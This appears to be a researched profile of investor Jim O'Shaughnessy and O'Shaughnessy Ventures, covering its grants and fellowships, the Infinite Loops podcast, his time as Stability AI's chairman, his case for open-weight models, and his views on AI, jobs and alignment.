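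The programme has grown quickly. The table uses figures from OpenGrants and three O'Shaughnessy Ventures announcements: *Nate Forster Will Advance Expertise Research by Building a Research Tool*, O'Shaughnessy Ventures (2025) and O'Shaughnessy Ventures (2026). The last column is based on an assumed $100,000 per fellow and $10,000 per grantee.

| Year | Fellowships | Grants | Cost at those amounts |
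| :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: |
| 2024 | 10 planned | 20 planned | $1.20 million |
| 2025 | 12 planned | 22 awarded | $1.42 million |
| 2026 | 21 announced by September | up to 20 planned | up to $2.30 million |

The 2026 total may be lower because OSV now offers fellows "up to" $100,000 instead of promising the full sum. It had planned to award at most 20 fellowships that year, according to O'Shaughnessy Ventures (2026), but has already awarded more.

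The recipients have little in common. A married couple with young children, among the first fellows, made a documentary about an unconventional school. An accountant in India who performs as Just used a $10,000 grant to make a music video with traditional Indian songs. O'Shaughnessy says it drew tens of millions of downloads and got him onto national television. A grantee in Africa found that imported sanitary pads cost more than many women could afford, so he and his mostly female staff developed a cheaper version from banana leaves and other local materials. When O'Shaughnessy described the project, the grantee was turning it into a company and had asked OSV to invest. The grants can therefore lead to investments, although they give OSV no claim on them.

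O'Shaughnessy chose which successes to talk about, and we have only his word that the music video was popular. Many of the company's announcements describe plans. For example, *Meet the 2025 O'Shaughnessy Fellows* (2025) introduces Israel Balogun, who spent 12 years homeless and wants to build a village in Nigeria for 200 homeless people. To judge the programme, we would need to know how many such projects were finished and how many would have gone ahead without the money.

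Recipients also get access to one another. O'Shaughnessy had expected a useful network to take at least five years to form, but says it already has. At one of the annual meetings, a scientist developing a home test for babies' stools sat next to a writer who knew about marketing, and within an hour and a half the writer had given her a new plan for selling the test.

### Infinite Loops

*Infinite Loops* is older than O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which now owns it. O'Shaughnessy released the first episode on 25 November 2019, while he was still at OSAM, with two guests known on financial Twitter as Ramp Capital and Super Mugatu. The second, with the short seller Jim Chanos, followed three months later. An early description of the show, reproduced by Upcarta, names O'Shaughnessy and Jamie Catherwood as hosts. Catherwood was an associate at OSAM and ran Investor Amnesia, a website about financial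 history, according to a16z. In January 2021 he was still joining O'Shaughnessy to discuss an interview after the guest had left. By spring 2024, the show's description named only O'Shaughnessy.

New episodes of Infinite Loops come out on Thursdays. Each is a loosely structured conversation, usually 68 to 88 minutes long. O'Shaughnessy often ends by asking what the guest would do as emperor of the world. The OSVerse's *Sitemap* (2026), the archive of OSV's newsletter, reaches episode 317 at the end of May 2026. At one episode a week, the show would reach about episode 344 by early December.

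At first the guests mostly came from finance. In 2020 O'Shaughnessy interviewed the fund strategist Michael Green about how index funds affect the market. Of six guests in spring 2024, only the blogger and fund manager Eddy Elfenbein was there to talk about investing. The others included the head of a company that uses AI to find new uses for existing drugs and a 17-year-old who had left school to work at a start-up. In *AI and Our System Reshuffle* (2025), O'Shaughnessy and the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary discussed how AI could reorganize knowledge work.

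The 2026 archive of *Infinite Loops* suggests a broader change than a move from markets to technology. Of the 23 episodes from January to May, one has AI in its title and another, the interview with Daecius, is largely about it. Two titles mention stocks or finance. The rest cover subjects such as ancient Greece, self-deception, a night market in Queens and the trade in second-hand clothes. O'Shaughnessy's interest in AI is clear elsewhere in his work, but it isn't the podcast's main subject.

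The podcast helps the rest of the company a good deal. Jimmy Soni, now editor-in-chief of Infinite Books, came on in spring 2024 to talk about what was wrong with publishing. Tepper and other authors have appeared around the time their books came out, and fellows also come on as guests. Ed William recently came on to discuss *No One's Coming to Save You*, a book about David Rhoiney, a surgeon who advises OSV. Infinite Books publishes it on 8 December 2026.

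It is less clear how many people this reaches. O'Shaughnessy Ventures' *Infinite Media* claims more than 2 million downloads. That averages a little over 6,000 for each of about 320 episodes, a respectable audience for a long interview but a small one for selling books.

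## How did he come to focus on AI?

O'Shaughnessy took up AI partly because of his background in quantitative investing. He told Ritholtz in 2024 that he saw machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from data, as "the next frontier for quant". He said the "dirty little secret" of quantitative investors was that they used pretty much the same models as one another. If so, a firm that ranks stocks on the familiar factors has little to set it apart.

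O'Shaughnessy says he wished for something like AI much earlier. In early 2026 he told Daecius, his chief of staff, that in about 1983 he had filled page after page of a journal pleading for it to arrive. This is his own account, though he says Daecius has seen the pages.

### Machine learning at OSAM

OSAM had already tried the idea in its research. In *ML & Investing Part 1*, an article on the firm's website, Kevin Zatloukal (2018) applied machine learning to OSAM's own factors. A conventional factor model is linear, so each step towards cheapness adds the same amount to a stock's expected return. Zatloukal instead used "decision stumps". Each stump splits stocks by one yes-or-no test, such as whether a stock is among the cheapest 30%, and predicts one return for each group. A single stump predicts badly, so the computer builds a series of them, each focused on the cases the earlier ones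 got wrong, and combines their predictions. The combined model can fit a curve or a step as easily as a straight line.

He gave the program monthly data on large companies going back to 1964. For value and for momentum, it predicted higher returns only for the best-ranked 30% to 40% of stocks and didn't distinguish among the rest. That fits poorly with the OSAM backtests in which the most expensive stocks did disastrously, although those backtests weren't limited to large companies.

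A model this flexible can fit almost any set of past data, which makes the old problem of data snooping worse. To counter this, Zatloukal held back a fifth of the data and judged the model only on that. He demonstrated the approach by predicting which college football players would succeed as professionals. A standard statistical method got 13.7% of cases wrong on the data it had learned from and 23.8% wrong on the held-back data. The stumps got 22.6% of the held-back cases wrong. He gave no comparable error rate for stocks.

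Zatloukal (2019), in *ML & Investing Part 2*, moved on to clustering, in which the computer sorts examples into groups. Patrick O'Shaughnessy (2020), in *O'Shaughnessy Quarterly Letter Q4 2019*, then listed machine learning among the areas where the team had made "massive learning leaps". But the change he reported to the models OSAM used was a better measure of profits, and he didn't name machine learning among the continuing projects. So OSAM was studying machine learning well before 2022, but nothing in these pieces suggests that it used machine learning to pick clients' stocks, and Jim O'Shaughnessy wrote none of them.

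### Stable Diffusion and the $101 million

O'Shaughnessy himself moved into AI through Stability AI, a London start-up run by a former hedge fund manager, Emad Mostaque. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. Rivals such as OpenAI kept their image models on their own computers and let people send requests. Stability published its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so anyone could download the model, run it and retrain it for a new purpose. O'Shaughnessy says this is what attracted him. He also says nobody had done it before, which is an overstatement, since researchers had published the weights of BLOOM, a large language model, the month before.

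Stability needed money badly. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that the company had fallen behind on its Amazon computing bills. Smaller investors had recently valued it at $100 million. On 19 September it raised $101 million at a $1 billion valuation.

Accounts differ on the part O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV) played in that round. AIwire's *Stability AI Announces $101M in Funding for Open-Source AI* (2022), a copy of the company's press release, names OSV as a lead alongside the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed. Wilson Sonsini (2022), the law firm that advised Stability, uses almost identical wording, so it adds little evidence. Mathews and Garfinkle, who reviewed hundreds of pages of documents, name only Coatue and Lightspeed as leads, and the encyclopedia entry *Stability AI* describes OSV as "also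 participating". None of these sources gives OSV's share. Coatue had agreed to invest $50 million, about half the total, so OSV was probably a much smaller investor that Stability chose to list with the leads.

O'Shaughnessy became executive chairman in September, while he was still at OSAM. The day after Stability announced the round, he released an interview with Mostaque on his podcast. Infinite Loops' *Emad Mostaque — The Future of AI* (2022) covers jobs, alignment and why closed AI is a bad business model.

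### What he did as chairman

*Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reports that by October 2023 Stability was spending about $8 million a month, after making $1.2 million in revenue that August. At that rate, $101 million would last about a year. Intel lent it just under $50 million in October through a note that could convert into shares. Stability also approached other AI companies about a sale, though its spokesperson denied that it was trying to sell.

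The investors had lost patience with Mostaque long before that. By the end of January 2023, Coatue's representative on the board was telling the company to hire a new chief executive. That June, Forbes alleged that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Coatue and Lightspeed gave up their places in the boardroom in the autumn, and on 24 October Coatue wrote to demand that Mostaque resign.

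According to Mathews and Garfinkle, the four remaining directors were Mostaque, two other Stability executives and O'Shaughnessy. Coatue wanted directors from outside management to approve future bonuses and payments to executives. O'Shaughnessy was the only candidate, though his own title was executive chairman. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments.

A chairman's conduct matters most at this point, but very little is on record about O'Shaughnessy's. Mathews and Garfinkle interviewed 20 investors, founders and former employees, but they mention him only once and don't say which side he took. He couldn't have removed Mostaque, who owned at least 75% of the shares, according to Bloomberg's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024). O'Shaughnessy could have objected or resigned, but it isn't known whether he objected in private.

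Mostaque resigned in March 2024, after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, according to Fortune (2024). He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI. In Stability AI's announcement, O'Shaughnessy thanked him for his "relentless commitment" to the company and to open source.

In June Stability AI (2024) announced a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, and a new executive chairman, Sean Parker, the former president of Facebook. O'Shaughnessy retired as chairman after 21 months. OSV invested in the new round, which raised about $80 million, and he said he would remain an investor. Coatue and Lightspeed also invested again, even though Mostaque was no longer in charge.

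### His case for open weights

O'Shaughnessy's main argument is that if a few companies own all the powerful models, they decide what everyone else may do with them. In O'Shaughnessy Ventures' *Jim's AMA 11 January 2023* (2023), a public question-and-answer session on Twitter, he said he didn't want his grandchildren to grow up in a "giant panopticon controlled by a few". A panopticon is a prison laid out so that one guard can watch every cell. He has since added that people will trust an AI with far more of their information if they know nobody else can see it. Open weights help keep that information private because people can run the model on their own computers.

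He also argues that no small group can think of every use for a model. He says that soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, outsiders built about 200 apps and other tools, some of which surprised the experts. He compares this to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet because thousands of programmers have improved it.

The comparison with Linux is only partly right. A programmer can read Linux's code, find a mistake and correct it for everybody. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so people mostly adapt their own copies, and training the next big model still takes a company with a lot of money. Stability had trouble paying for training. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company was giving its models away and looking for revenue elsewhere. Meanwhile, its rival Midjourney, which kept its weights private, was releasing improved versions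 very quickly.

The argument about power is stronger. Stability could work against the concentration of power even though Mostaque held three-quarters of its shares, because once it had published the weights, neither he nor anyone who bought the company could take them back. If Stability had gone bankrupt in 2023, people would have kept Stable Diffusion.

For the same reason, nobody can take the model away from those who misuse it. Bergen and Metz cite fake pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and Donald Trump running from the FBI as examples of what such tools can do. These are weak evidence against open weights, since the Pope's picture came from Midjourney. But Midjourney can ban a user or block a word, whereas anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion can switch off its safety filter, and people have used altered copies to make sexual images of real women without their consent.

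In the 2023 session, O'Shaughnessy replied that there are dangers but every tool has good and bad uses. Fire, he said, helped our brains develop but also burns down houses, so we have alarms and fire departments. He said Stability had "many initiatives" of that kind but didn't describe them. The comparison is flawed because a fire department can put out a fire in someone else's house, but Stability had no way to reach a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

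The other complaint was about copyright. O'Shaughnessy said in the same session that Stability wanted to help picture agencies such as Getty, not put them out of business. It would be "a Switzerland", training models for clients on their own private data and staying out of their markets. Six days later, Getty announced that it was suing Stability in London for copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Getty lost most of the case in November 2025. It had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, so the judge didn't rule on whether the training was lawful. Stability's head of audio, Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned in 2023 over the company's approach to copyright. O'Shaughnessy's promise of neutrality might reassure clients worried about competition, but it doesn't address the objection that Stability should have paid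 for the pictures.

### Becoming "AI first"

At OSV, O'Shaughnessy began with plans for using AI in publishing. In 2024 he told Ritholtz that Infinite Books could use it to translate a book into French or Spanish. An author could record a minute of speech, he said, and have an audiobook in their own voice, even in a language they didn't speak. If a book sold unusually well in Omaha, an AI agent could look for podcasts there and write to them. He gave no example of a book on which Infinite Books had used all these tools.

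A year later he told Ritholtz that OSV was looking at software that detects stress in a speaker's voice. The obvious use is on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Someone first analyses a recording of the executive talking about something else, to allow for people who are always nervous in public, and the software then marks the moments in the call when the stress jumps. It can't distinguish an executive who is hiding something from one who just dislikes the question. O'Shaughnessy was excited by the early results, but he didn't mention any test of whether stocks do worse after the jumps, which he would have demanded in *What Works on Wall Street*.

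By early 2026 he was calling OSV "AI first", meaning that AI should do anything it can do. His conversation with Daecius gives a fair idea of what that involves:

- Before recommending a book to a stranger by email, OSV uses AI to find people likely to enjoy it and to look at what they have written.
- Daecius wanted some information from a customer database and was too tired to learn how it worked. He gave the AI Lab, OSV's in-house software group, the database's access key, and its system fetched the answer.
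- O'Shaughnessy writes his novel, a thriller, in longhand, then asks an AI to tell him how bad it is. If he doesn't like the reply, he challenges it to do better.

He thinks AI let him do ten years of research for the novel in nine months, though he admits nobody calculated this. A more convincing example is a tool his staff now use almost every day. He asked Daecius for a written proposal for it, and Daecius spent the weekend building a working version instead.

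Daecius got his job partly by promising to be O'Shaughnessy's "last human chief of staff". The tasks O'Shaughnessy wants AI to take over are modest: reading his email, telling him what he needs to know and rearranging his to-do list around the day's meetings. He also said current systems have poor memories and no curiosity, so they don't work out what a person is trying to ask. A colleague is working on the memory problem, and O'Shaughnessy said they appeared to have a solution. OSV will still need a person to decide what is worth building until AI systems become curious.

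### Does the centaur win?

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz in 2024 that the winning approach would be "human plus machine", which he calls the centaur model. He expected AI alone to produce many films and much writing, most of it bad. His example of the centaur model was Wand, graphics software in which OSV has invested. An artist gives it their own work, asks for variations, develops the best one by hand and sends it back for another round. One artist told O'Shaughnessy that he loved the result but would never have thought of it himself.

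The word comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov began playing matches in which both players could consult a computer, and for some years a good player with a program could beat a program alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, looked at 106 experiments in other kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to make decisions worse and creative work better, which is encouraging for Wand. Adding the AI helped when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person when the AI was better made the result worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

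The experiments used AI systems that are several years old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. So the centaur looks promising for work where people still have better judgment, but there is less of that work each year. O'Shaughnessy says his clones beat the fund managers because models have no emotions, which is also an argument for leaving the person out.

### Jobs and risk

In 2024 O'Shaughnessy was optimistic about AI's effect on work. He told Ritholtz that it would take over the drudgery and create jobs nobody could yet imagine, as it had already created the job of prompt engineer, someone who writes instructions for AI models. By 2026 he was more worried, and told Daecius that there would be a "dislocation" and that society had to look after the people it hurt. He had in mind someone aged 55 who had done the same job for 30 years, rather than talented people, who he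 thought would find new ways to do what they love. He said he didn't want to see pitchforks in Union Square and would try anything to fix the problem, but he didn't propose a policy.

Early evidence suggests he was worrying about the wrong generation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were mainly in work that AI can do by itself, with little sign of them where it mostly assists people. Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed experienced staff. OSV shows how that can happen, since O'Shaughnessy says it doesn't need 100 people because of AI.

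O'Shaughnessy has a financial interest in AI. OSV has invested in Stability AI, Wand and several companies that use AI in education, and it hopes to sell software from the AI Lab. He told Daecius that enthusiasts like themselves weren't promoting AI enough. He blamed much of the hostility toward AI on "moral panic", like earlier alarms over novels and pocket calculators, and on people protecting their own positions.

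He does worry that false ideas now spread faster and further than they used to, and that AI could shut people in bubbles of their own opinions. OSV is developing an app that recommends books and films, and he wants it to include things the user wouldn't have chosen. But he said nothing in that conversation about regulating AI, and he showed little concern about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have, which is the problem that most worries safety researchers. O'Shaughnessy agreed with Daecius, who called the debate silly because "we can't even align ourselves" and said the word didn't mean much.

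People's disagreement about what they want makes alignment harder, but the word still has meaning. Daecius had just described the problem himself in explaining his view that AI would need something like human drives before it could act on its own initiative. He said this made him nervous because such a system might end up with "really weird incentives". O'Shaughnessy joked that he would like a prototype in a week.
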